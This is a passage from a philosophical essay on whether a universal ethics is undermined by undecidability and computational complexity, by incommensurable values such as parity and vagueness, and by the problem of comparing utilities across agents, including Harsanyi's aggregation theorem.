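Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard could do better. They also point out that the theorem concerns the worst case. The share of cases that are difficult is hard even to state, because there are infinitely many programs and the share depends on how one encodes them. For real intelligent machines, they recommend that producers supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. A guard that released only engineers with valid proofs would always reach a decision and would never release a dangerous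 one, but it would wrongly detain anyone whose harmless software came without a proof.

All the undecidability in this case comes from the software. The moral rule is simple, and a relativist who accepted it only for one town's railway would have the same trouble applying it. So would an insurer with no interest in ethics who wanted to know whether the switch was safe. The case therefore gives no reason to prefer a local ethics to a universal one, though it does give reason to doubt that any ethics in which consequences matter can include a procedure that always finds the right answer.

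In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from the halting problem. The argument concerns machines that infer their moral principles from examples of human conduct. Passamonti imagines a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. It has judged a strike on an airbase acceptable and is on course when civilians gather near the target. It must now reconsider, and if its reasoning never ends, it will carry out the strike without having decided whether to go ahead. A "Moral Checking Machine" that could tell in advance, for any circumstances, whether the drone's reasoning would end would have to solve the halting problem. Passamonti infers that nobody can guarantee that the drone will always reach a decision, and that it is therefore not a moral agent.

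This inference seems too quick. The halting problem rules out a checker that works for every program, but a checker could still exist for the program in this drone. A designer could also add a timer that calls off the strike if there is no decision within two seconds. That would guarantee an outcome but lead to some mistakes, and human operators make mistakes under time pressure too. Passamonti holds that a human operator would always decide, but gives no argument that human deliberation always ends in time, and grants that some of the drone's decisions are computable. These objections still leave a good reason not to make "carry on with the strike" the default.

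### An arbiter whose verdict changes the act

The railway software does the same thing whatever the guard concludes about it. The construction used to prove the halting theorem applies more directly when an agent's conduct depends on how it is judged.

Suppose the farmers and the colony agree to consult an arbiter, a program that takes a description of any agent and its situation and always outputs, after finitely many steps, either "wrong" or "not wrong" for what the agent is about to do. The colony gets a copy and plans to run it on its own case, then flood an occupied farmhouse if the output is "not wrong" and leave the valley alone if the output is "wrong". Assume that flooding an occupied farmhouse is wrong and that leaving the valley alone is not. Then either output is mistaken. So no arbiter can correctly judge in advance every act of every agent that is able to run a copy of it.

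There is still a fact about how the colony acts. If the output is "not wrong", the colony floods the farmhouse and acts wrongly, as any bystander can see. Another arbiter that the colony doesn't consult could predict this. The original arbiter could avoid the problem by judging plans instead of acts. A plan to drown people whenever a machine outputs "not wrong" is bad, and its content doesn't depend on what the machine outputs.

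The argument is more awkward for someone who holds that acts are wrong *because* the arbiter condemns them. On that view the arbiter could not be mistaken, so if its output for flooding an occupied farmhouse were "not wrong", the flooding would be permissible. Anyone who finds this absurd already thinks that a standard exists apart from the arbiter.

### Rice's theorem and moral agents

If we could find out which agents are moral, we could trust them without judging their every act. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, seems to prevent us from finding this out for agents whose minds are programs. The theorem concerns a program's input–output behaviour, meaning what output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs' behaviour has a given property and others' does not, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has that property. Fox reports that Alfonseca and colleagues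 used this theorem in 2021 to argue that nobody can decide in general whether an intelligent machine will harm humans.

Fox objects that Rice's theorem applies only to traits that depend solely on input–output behaviour, so that two programs giving the same outputs for the same inputs either both have the trait or both lack it. Having exactly 50 internal states is not such a trait, and anyone can check it by counting. Fox conjectures that being moral isn't one either, because speed matters. In his example, a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and colliding with a car. Suppose two programs would choose the same course, one in half a second and the other in an hour. They have the same input–output behaviour, but a bus with the slower program goes over the cliff. If a program must be reasonably fast to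 be moral, it does not follow from Rice's theorem alone that morality is undecidable.

Fox does not claim that morality is therefore decidable, and the railway case suggests that it isn't. The switch software in that case always finishes within a known time limit, but no procedure can decide in general whether such software will ever cause harm. So if a moral program must finish within a similar limit and never give a certain harmful command on any input, no procedure can identify all and only the moral programs. Fox's objection defeats one argument for undecidability, but requiring programs to finish quickly does not make morality decidable when the number of possible inputs is unlimited.

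### Questions that take too long

A decidable question may still take too long to answer. Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. They usually call a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and intractable if it must grow faster, as 2^n does. The distinction is rough, since a problem that needs n^100 steps counts as tractable but would take too long to solve in practice.

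*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) starts with the easiest case for a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes. The agent has an oracle that gives the moral value of any course of action in one step, so it doesn't need to predict outcomes. With n possible actions, it finds the best one in about n steps. If it may perform up to two of them, it must compare n(n + 1)/2 plans, or n² if the order of the actions matters, which is still manageable. If it may perform any number of them, there are 2^n − 1 plans, or more than n! (the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n) if order matters. Four actions give 15 plans, or 64 if order matters. Thirty give more than a billion even if order doesn't matter. At a billion plans per second, comparing these unordered plans would take 13 days for fifty actions and about 37 years for sixty. A computer twice as fast could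 handle only one more action in the same time.

This growth occurs because actions interact. If a plan's value were the sum of its parts' values, the agent could include every action with a positive value and leave out the rest. Stenseke compares the problem to a salad bar where pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes are both delicious but disgusting together, so a diner can't find the best salad by rating each ingredient separately.

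Other agents multiply the possibilities. Stenseke mentions an early analysis of the complexity of ethical actions that Reynolds published in 2005. A single agent choosing one of three actions at each of five steps has 243 possible plans. Ten such agents have 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, joint plans, and going through them at a billion per second would take about 23 million years. Again, this assumes that the choices interact. If each of the 50 choices contributed separately to the total, 150 evaluations would be enough.

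Rule-based theories can also require a lot of computation, because duties can interact. Checking a proposed act against a list of prohibitions takes only about as many steps as there are prohibitions. But suppose an agent has many duties of the form "keep this promise, or compensate that person, or stay away from a third". Checking whether a given plan fulfils all of them is quick, while finding such a plan may require a search through exponentially many plans. This is a version of the Boolean satisfiability problem. No known method solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe, without proof, that none exists. Stenseke traces further difficulties for rule-based theories to the generality of their rules, to situations in which agents must anticipate one another, and to the logic of obligation.

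Virtue theories avoid both calculation and rules by relying on an agent that has learned to see what situations require. On Stenseke's analysis, the difficulty then lies in the learning. If situations differ in just twenty yes-or-no features, there are more than a million kinds of situation, and an agent cannot infer from examples of some kinds what the others require unless there is a pattern. It therefore matters whether right acts share a pattern that finite minds can learn, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued they do, against the particularists.

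Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but the word "perfect" matters because the analysis mostly considers exact solutions. Stenseke's reasons are that the theories prescribe the best act and that it is hard to say how close to the best is close enough. If the best plan has a value of 100, for example, an approximate method might guarantee only 50. That is a fair challenge to approximation, but a theory that requires agents only to do well enough may be able to meet it. The results also describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, so they don't rule out exact solutions to small problems. A doctor deciding which of four treatments to combine has only 15 combinations to consider.

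None of this work decisively favours one family of theories, or moral relativism. A local code that required people to choose the best joint plan for their village would take as much computation to apply as a universal one with the same number of agents and actions. A universal ethics has more agents to consider, but it could take very little computation if it consisted of a few simple prohibitions for each agent.

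### Truth without a procedure

Even if no procedure can settle some moral questions, or none can settle them in time, a defender of universal ethics can reply that a criterion of rightness need not be a decision procedure. The philosopher Eugene Bales defended act-utilitarianism this way in 1971. Act-utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no available alternative produces more utility, and this can be true even if, as Sidgwick allowed, people do better by following some other method. In a passage that Lopez-Wild quotes, the decision theorist James Joyce defends expected utility theory in the same way, and adds that no sensible person should propose it as a decision procedure. In the railway case, then, releasing the engineer is right if her software is harmless, even if no one can ever find out that it is.

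Arithmetic shows that a subject can have truths even when no procedure can settle all its questions. For any program and input, one can translate the claim that the program never halts on that input into a statement about whole numbers. A procedure that sorted all statements of arithmetic into true and false would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. Few mathematicians conclude from this that arithmetic has no truths or that its truths vary between cultures.

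The parallel does not show that moral truth is like arithmetical truth. Even in mathematics, intuitionists hold that a statement is true only if there is a proof of it. Some philosophers similarly hold that moral truths are whatever a certain procedure of deliberation would produce. On that view, a question has no answer if the procedure never reaches one. Undecidability is therefore a much more serious problem for people who make moral truth depend on a procedure than for people who think moral standards hold independently of any procedure.

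It also affects the claim that all agents would converge after ideal reflection with unlimited time. If "unlimited" means any finite number of steps, no single method of reflection that a program could carry out would settle every case like the engineer's. An ideal reflector that could complete infinitely many steps would find out which programs never halt, but no physical agent can do this. Agents might still converge on standards, such as that harmless engineers should go free, without being able to tell which engineers are harmless.

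Some critics think that real agents never encounter undecidability. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has argued that the universe is finite and that definitions of artificial agents should therefore avoid infinite sets. A computer with finite memory and no outside input has only finitely many configurations. If it runs for more steps than it has configurations, it must have repeated one and will loop forever, so the halting problem for such machines is decidable. Similarly, if the railway switch has finite memory, the guard could in principle explore every state that any signals could produce.

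In practice this mostly replaces one obstacle with another, because a memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible configurations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real software usually has a structure that allows shortcuts, but nobody can count on finding them. Finiteness doesn't help with the self-defeating arbiter, because the colony needs only enough time and memory to run the arbiter once and then do whatever makes the output false.

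### Duties that depend on computing power

Because a criterion differs from a procedure, a moral standard can be true even when an agent has no way to apply it, but it may then lack authority over that agent. According to a principle usually credited to Kant, an agent ought to do something only if it can. The guard can open the cell door or keep it shut, but it cannot reliably open the door when the engineer is harmless and keep it shut when she isn't. If "can" means only that the act is physically possible, the guard may have a duty to release her that it has no way of recognising. If "can" requires the ability to find the right act, a guard that cannot check the software in time has no such duty, but a faster guard in the same position does.

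On this second reading, an agent's duties vary with its computing power. That alone does not make ethics relative, because the ability to work something out in time is plausibly a morally relevant difference between agents. A universal standard might require every agent to do the best it can identify with the resources it has. This standard would apply to the colony, the farmers and a guard with a slow processor, but would require different acts from them.

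But under this standard, an agent could escape demanding duties by making itself slower or declining to think, so the standard would need to include some duty to acquire and use computing power. It would also have to specify when an agent has thought for long enough. Stopping too early leads to mistakes, while thinking for too long may let the trolley reach the workers. Finding the best moment to stop is another calculation, possibly harder than the first, and the agent would then have to decide how long to spend on that one too. At some point it has to stop calculating and act on a rule of thumb whose merits it has not worked out. A defender of the criterion can accept this, since there may still be a fact about which rule of thumb would serve a given agent best, even if the agent can never establish it.

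## Values that share no common measure

A verdict may also be missing for a reason that more computing power wouldn't fix. Suppose the farmers find an ancient burial ground on the valley floor, and they know exactly how much food a flood would bring and what it would destroy. They may still be unable to tell whether the harvest is worth the loss, and there may be nothing more for them to find out. This difficulty arises within a single evaluation, before anyone compares the farmers' gains with the colony's.

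### Ranking without a unit

Two values are incommensurable if they share no unit of measurement, so nobody can say how much of one would make up for a given loss of the other. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers do not use these words consistently. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that "incommensurable" covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Joseph Raz, who did much to shape the modern debate, used the two words interchangeably.

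The distinction is useful because things can be ranked without being measured. A geologist can order minerals by which scratches which without knowing how much harder one is than another. The colony's ranking by dryness first and quiet second also covers every pair of plans, although no amount of quiet makes up for any loss of dryness. But Koons points out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence* that a ranking alone is sometimes not enough to settle choices that involve risk.

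Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, argues that values cannot be comparable without being commensurable. He considers two possible exceptions. One value might have absolute priority over another, as dryness has for the colony, or one might be infinitely more valuable than another. Reiff asks how anyone could establish which value has priority without measuring both on a common scale. He argues that "infinitely more valuable" is also a comparison, so one value must exceed the other in some respect, and that respect provides the scale.

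Every comparison needs a respect in which the things are compared, but it does not need a unit. The geologist ranks minerals by hardness without one. The colony's ranking is a clearer counterexample, because no utility function can represent it when dryness and quiet vary continuously. Reiff is more persuasive when he doubts that many human values have absolute priority over others. Few people would refuse an enormous gain in economic equality to avoid the slightest loss of equal opportunity.

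Reiff also argues that morality "as we know it" presupposes widespread incommensurability. If all goods were commensurable and in unlimited supply, a wrongdoer could compensate the victim so fully that the victim would be indifferent between this and never having been wronged. Reiff concludes that the wrongdoer would then have no reason to refrain, and morality would be little more than a price list. But most people think torture is wrong even if the torturer compensates the victim. On his view, people accept incommensurability before they have a morality, and no moral theory can show it to be true or false.

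One could instead condemn torture for what the torturer does to someone who has not consented, however good the outcome. Reiff replies that even theories of this kind have to consider consequences, but they can consider other things too. Still, his argument challenges the assumption that incommensurability can only be a problem for ethics.

### The small-improvement argument

The farmers' regret over whatever they give up would not show that their options are incomparable. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. The usual argument for incomparability relies on a different test, which Raz applied to the choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist.

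The first premise is that neither the legal career nor the musical career is better than the other. The second is that the legal career with a slightly higher salary, say $1,000 more, is better than the original legal career. The third is that even the better-paid legal career is not better than the musical one. If the original two careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so the better-paid legal career would be better than the musical one. That contradicts the third premise, so the original careers are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better.

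*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) gives a more abstract version of the argument that doesn't depend on these particular judgements. It assumes only that, for some pairs of very different careers, one extra dollar of salary cannot turn the worse career into the better one. Suppose a legal career pays so badly that it is worse than the musical one, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better. Since no single dollar takes it from worse to better, at some salary it must be neither. If it were exactly as good as the musical career at that salary, fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better. A one-dollar difference would then take it from worse to better, which the assumption rules out.

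### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is ignorance. Perhaps one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and we just cannot tell which. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. A woman tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what she could be missing, since the question is only what tastes better to her. (Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee might fade before she finishes the tea, so Chang also offers a choice between two dresses hanging side by side.)

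Nobody has the same authority over which career is better, so the ignorance view might still hold for careers. Chang asks us to imagine a hiring committee that studies the work of two philosophers thoroughly and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She thinks the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who calls it a mistake should explain why careful people keep making it. The demand is reasonable, but one possible explanation is that people who search hard for a difference without finding one tend to conclude that there isn't one.

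Raz accepted the argument and held that such options are incomparable. Chang objects that he assumed options can compare in only three ways. She proposes a fourth, parity, which can hold between things that are good in very different ways. Options on a par are comparable in her sense, although neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang's argument for this compares Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity. Suppose that neither is more creative and that the small-improvement argument shows they are not equally creative. Imagine a long line of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before in one respect and otherwise the same. The line ends with Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor who is plainly less creative than Mozart and so comparable to him. Chang claims that one such small difference cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Working back up the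 line from Talentlessi, every sculptor is therefore comparable to Mozart, including Michelangelo.

This resembles the old argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is a heap. Chang denies that her reasoning exploits vagueness in this way, but critics disagree. *The small improvement argument* (2008) raises a related objection to the original argument, contending that it cannot distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to the vagueness of "better than".

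Broome holds in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that vagueness explains all such cases. On the account he uses, a vague word has many admissible precise versions, and a sentence is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. The legal career is better on some precise versions of "better" and the musical career is better on others. Each precise version either ranks one career above the other or makes them equal, so the first premise is not definitely true.

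Broome once supported this view with the general principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who cares only whether the country he holidays in is large. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

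Broome's remaining case rests mainly on the idea that betterness comes in degrees. If a legal career improves steadily, it seems to compare more and more favourably with a musical one, even before it is definitely better. Vagueness accounts for this, since the legal career is better on a growing number of precise versions of "better". If the careers were incomparable, these improvements would seem to leave the legal career's standing unchanged until it suddenly became better. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incomparability, and describes a model of value that includes both.

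### What remains of the ranking

If the ignorance view is right, a universal ethics could rank every pair of options yet be unusable in hard cases. The question about the burial ground would have a right answer that the farmers failed to find.

Incomparability leaves a partial ordering. Flooding the valley for crops and leaving it dry may both be undominated, meaning that no available plan is better than either. But flooding it and planting nothing is worse than both, so the ordering still rules that plan out. If the first two plans are instead on a par, both are still undominated, but a definite comparative relation holds between them. On Broome's view, it is definitely true that one of them is at least as good as the other, but not definite which.

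Partial orderings have standard mathematical representations, but those representations don't settle whether the farmers may choose either plan. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards of justified choice. Optimisation requires an option at least as good as every alternative, so neither plan qualifies if the two are incomparable. Maximisation requires only that no alternative be better, so both plans qualify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Chang takes an intermediate position, on which a choice between options on a par can be justified but a choice between incomparable ones cannot.

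Maximisation seems more plausible here. The farmers have good reasons for each plan, and doing nothing until one proves better is also a choice, possibly a bad one. A universal ethics could permit every agent in their position to choose either plan. Its guidance would then be incomplete, but ethics wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion. If vagueness explains the case, even the permission is unclear, because neither choice is definitely permissible or definitely wrong.

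### Permissible choices that end badly

A series of permissible choices can leave someone worse off than he could have been. Broome adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who must either stay with his mother, who needs him, or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. On the first day he can leave by a fairly safe route, but he stays. By the next day only a more dangerous route remains, and he leaves. If staying is neither better nor worse than either journey, neither choice was worse than its alternative, yet he ends up making the dangerous journey when he could have made the safer one.

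The student could avoid this by never taking an option worse than one he has already turned down. Broome suggested something similar in earlier work, where he argued that choosing law over music is also choosing it over less attractive careers in music. Such a rule makes what the student may do depend on what he has already declined, and it doesn't explain why he may not reconsider. Chang's solution is that the student can create a new reason to stay by committing himself to his mother. But as Broome notes, Chang accepts that people may drift into a choice without committing themselves to anything.

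Broome thinks that vagueness explains the mistake better. On any precise version of "better", either the safe journey is better than staying, or staying is at least as good as the safe journey and therefore better than the dangerous one. So on every version, one of the student's choices was wrong, though there may be no definite answer about which. This gives the student little help on the second morning, and Broome himself denies that staying on the first day binds the student to stay on the second.

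Risk creates another difficulty, which Caspar Hare described in 2010. Suppose a legal and a musical career are on a par and remain so if either salary rises slightly. You must choose between two schemes that assign you a career by coin toss. On the first, heads gives you law and tails gives you music, each with a small bonus. On the second, heads gives you music and tails gives you law, with no bonus. The first scheme seems better because it offers the same chance of each career, plus extra money. Yet however the coin lands, the outcome of the first scheme is not better than the outcome of the second. Hare recommends taking the bonus, but philosophers still disagree. An ethics that allows for parity therefore needs an additional principle for risky choices.

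### Plural values and objective ones

Ethics can be objective even if some values are incomparable. Incomparability refutes only the stronger claim that an objective ethics gives a single best answer to every question. It could be true for every agent that neither plan is better than the other, and also that both are better than flooding the graves for nothing. Some people infer from such cases that ethics is not objective, because if no fact settles whether the harvest matters more than the graves, each agent or culture must decide. But the absence of some facts about what is better does not imply the absence of all of them.

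Isaiah Berlin held that values are objective and plural. He thought that people can recognise real values, such as liberty and equality, even in societies very different from their own, but that these values can conflict and no single scale can rank them all. His pluralism still allows some options to be compared. A vast gain in equality might justify a tiny loss of liberty, even if no general rule fixes how much of one is worth how much of the other.

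The natural law theorist John Finnis and his collaborators list seven or eight basic goods, including life, knowledge, friendship, play and religion, and hold that none of them is in itself better than another. Finnis extends this to different instances of the same good, such as a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains. He argues against consequentialism that an instruction to maximise net good is senseless if the goods cannot be summed. But he holds that some moral norms, including a ban on intentionally killing the innocent, apply to everyone. Such a ban can be universal without a common measure because applying it doesn't require adding up the goods on each side.

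Other precepts are harder to apply without a common measure. Finnis accepts the Golden Rule, which requires people to know which burdens they would find too great to bear themselves. He concedes that reason cannot make this comparison and leaves it to each person's discernment of their own feelings. Agents with different feelings could then follow the same rule and reach different verdicts. Koons objects that feelings cannot replace the comparison. Either they count in their own right, which makes them one more good to compare with the others, or they are only evidence that one option is better, in which case the options must already be comparable.

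Koons accepts that some goods are incomparable but denies that goods of different kinds always are. He thinks any rational person can see that saving a child's life matters more than a trivial amusement. He also argues that a nearly perfect instance of one good is better than a marginal instance of another. A life devoted to the few things a person does superbly may be incomparable with a more varied life that mixes excellence and mediocrity, but both are better than a life of deliberate mediocrity. These examples seem stronger than his explanation of them, which partly relies on a hierarchy of being with supernatural life at the top. One can accept the examples without the hierarchy, and they are enough to show that different goods can sometimes be compared without a common unit.

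Raz's account of one kind of incommensurability is more awkward for universalists. He considers a person offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. For Raz, being capable of a spouse's companionship involves regarding it as incommensurable with money. This attitude belongs to a social convention, and Chang objects that incommensurability then becomes relative to the conventions in which people take part. An extraterrestrial colony without marriage might have no reason to regard the offer as an insult. A universalist could reply that a single standard, such as not betraying relationships one has entered, covers both cases, but this standard would leave much to local practice.

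### Letting an agent's nature decide

The philosopher Alexander Pruss proposed in a 2015 blog post that agents' natures settle many of the conflicts that values leave open. On this theory, friendship and knowledge are necessarily good, and false beliefs are necessarily bad. These truths are enough to determine what to do when one option is better in every way, but this is rare. In other cases, each kind of agent has a nature that determines when it should be merciful rather than strictly just, and when it may be either. Humans have reliable intuitions about how humans should resolve such conflicts. Intelligent sharks would have a different nature, so human intuitions would be a poor guide to what a good shark should do.

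One objection is that if there is a correct way to resolve a conflict between goods, they were commensurable after all. In the discussion under the post, Pruss replies with an example about decorating Starfleet Academy, the space officers' school in *Star Trek*. Suppose diversity and simplicity in art are incommensurable, but human nature favours diversity and Vulcan nature favours simplicity. Neither design is better as a design, but it is better for the human to promote the diverse one and for the Vulcan to promote the simple one. Pruss calls this a qualified relativism, in which what is right depends on the kind of agent.

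The theory is still largely universal. All agents share the same basic values, and an individual cannot escape a requirement just by wanting something else. One could even state the theory as a single standard, that every agent ought to resolve conflicts as its nature directs. But Pruss's human and Vulcan may agree on every fact about the two designs and their effects, and each may still be right to oppose the other. This differs from the earlier example of an extraterrestrial whom it is permissible to punch, which involved one prohibition applied to bodies with different vulnerabilities. The theory also needs to explain why an agent's nature has this authority, especially over a human who understands the human way of resolving a conflict and rejects it.

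If the farmers' nature favours food over quiet and the colony's favours the reverse, each side may be right to try to get its way in the valley. Under the theory, each side then has something it should pursue, but there is no common verdict on what should happen to the valley. A human judge who ruled for the farmers might be following human nature correctly, but that would give the colony no reason to accept the ruling.

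## Comparing one agent's gains with another's

A utilitarian judge who wants a common verdict on the valley has to add the farmers' gains and losses to the colony's. Even if both sides have utility functions over gambles, their utilities are in different units, so the judge needs a way to convert one into the other.

The economist William Stanley Jevons was generally hopeful about measuring feelings. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1879) he pointed out that heat and electricity had also once seemed unmeasurable. He thought a person's choices show which of two pleasures is greater for that person, much as a pendulum shows the effects of gravity. But he saw no way to compare pleasures in different minds. One mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but if the ratio were the same for every feeling, both people would make the same choices and nobody could discover the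 difference.

Lionel Robbins (1932) used a similar point against the popular argument that redistributing money from rich to poor raises total utility because people value an extra pound less as their income rises. He accepted that a person's own preferences can show this pattern, but not that anyone can compare the value of a pound to a rich man with its value to a poor man. Two observers who disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another can ask A or watch what A does. But asking can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, since each may claim to get more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. If someone claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, Robbins thought nobody could prove him right or wrong.

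One could conclude from this that such comparisons are unknowable, that they are meaningless, or that they rest on a value judgement. Jevons's thousandfold difference between minds would be real but unknowable. Robbins held that comparisons are "essentially normative". An article in Mises Wire, a free-market outlet, points out that he did not call them meaningless in his later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, first published in 1938, though people sometimes credit him with that view. There he described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and wrote that political calculations that don't treat people as if they were equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting". He also called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

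An ethics that adds up gains across agents would be unusable if we could not know how those gains compare, and false if the comparisons were meaningless. Robbins's own view undermines universal ethics only if value judgements cannot be objectively true, which universalists deny. They can hold that the correct ethics determines how much A's gain counts against B's. But they must then justify this weighting as part of their ethics, and cannot treat it as a fact that a neutral observer could supply.

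### Two agents and three options

Suppose agents A and B must end up with one of three options, and their preferences over gambles give them the utilities in the first two rows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B's utility | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Total with B's utilities multiplied by 5 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Total with each agent's range set to 0–1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

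Adding the numbers as they stand gives X the highest total. Multiplying B's numbers by 5 changes none of B's preferences, so 0, 20 and 10 describe B just as well as 0, 4 and 2. But Y then has the highest total. Setting each agent's worst option at 0 and best at 1 gives Z the highest total. Three judges could therefore agree on every fact about what A and B prefer and still choose three different options.

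Let w be the weight on B's original numbers. The totals are then 10 for X, 4w for Y and 6 + 2w for Z. X has the highest total if w is below 2, Z if w is between 2 and 3, and Y if w is above 3. In these terms, Jevons's point is that no observation of A's and B's choices could reveal w.

Utilitarianism requires comparing agents' gains, but other theories require comparing their levels of well-being. John Harsanyi, an economist whose work connected expected utility with utilitarianism, explains the difference in his encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). His example of a theory that requires comparing levels is the utility version of John Rawls's maximin principle, which selects the option that gives the worst-off agent the most utility. With the original numbers, the worst-off agent gets 0 under X, 0 under Y and 2 under Z, so maximin selects Z. Adding 7 to each of B's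 numbers raises every total by 7, which leaves the utilitarian ranking unchanged. But the worst-off agent now gets 7 under X, 0 under Y and 6 under Z, so maximin selects X.

Harsanyi also shows that comparing levels can be enough to compare gains. Suppose A under X is exactly as well off as B under Y, and A under Y is exactly as well off as B under X. If each agent's utilities correctly measure the size of its own gains, A's gain of 10 from moving from Y to X must equal B's gain of 4 from moving from X to Y. That makes w 2.5, and Z wins. So a judge who could match the two agents' levels at two points could work out the exchange rate between their utilities.

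### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) contains a theorem that seems to justify adding utilities without first assuming that anyone can compare them. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a version with a fairly simple proof. It assumes that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each individual and the ranking by how good they are overall both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes Ex-Ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that overall goodness is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

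In the paper's example, Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each one's utility is 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. On the moral scale, the outcome where both get a banana has value 1, and the outcome where both get a coconut has value 0. Let p be the moral value of Ann getting a banana and Bob a coconut, and let q be the moral value of the reverse.

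An apple is exactly as good for Ann as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the apple and the gamble are equally good for both of them, and so equally good overall. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore has a moral value of a × p. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has a moral value of s × q.

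In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. The first is worth half the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and the second is worth half of (a × p) + (s × q). So the moral value of that outcome is (a × p) + (s × q), a weighted sum of their utilities.

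The weights p and q are moral judgements about how good it is for one person to get the best fruit while the other gets the worst. Since two bananas have a moral value of 1, p and q must add up to 1, and Ex-Ante Pareto requires both to be positive. The assumptions allow any such pair, including 0.99 for Ann and 0.01 for Bob. For A and B, the theorem therefore allows any positive w, so any of X, Y and Z can rank highest, depending on w.

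The theorem does rule out some choices. Suppose A valued Z at 4 instead of 6. An even chance of X or Y, worth 5 to A and 2 to B, would then be better than Z for A and just as good for B. No positive weight would make Z the best choice, although a judge who cared about spreading benefits evenly might still prefer it.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* notes that the weights may not be unique unless, for each individual, there is a pair of gambles between which only that individual has a preference. If two agents always wanted the same things, nothing would determine how to divide the weight between them. Amartya Sen also objected that nobody can determine the weights independently of the utility functions. Multiplying B's utilities by 5 and dividing B's weight by 5 leaves the overall ranking unchanged, so "equal weight for everyone" has no meaning until someone fixes the utility scales. Mongin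 (1994) proved a similar theorem for rules that must handle many possible sets of utility functions, but accepted that several questions about its interpretation remained unsettled.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem involves comparisons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome thought it presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey thought one can derive them from a fair social ranking together with individual preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves agree with Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2022 that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if comparing utilities, much as a rational gambler must act as if assigning probabilities even when there is little evidence. The analogy is helpful but limited. Evidence can often bring gamblers who start with different probabilities closer together, but if Jevons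 is right, there is no such evidence for judges who use different weights.

The weights are less of a problem if well-being is comparable on other grounds. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. With this principle, everyone's utilities can go on a single scale with equal weights. But the principle makes sense only if there are facts about when two people are at the same level of well-being, which the sceptic denies.

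Even a sum of utilities on one scale may not be a sum of well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not ruled this out. His theorem would then support a theory that gives priority to worse-off people, not utilitarianism. The theorem would still link distribution between people to risk for each person, because the same curve makes a moderate amount of well-being for certain better for each person than a double-or-nothing gamble.

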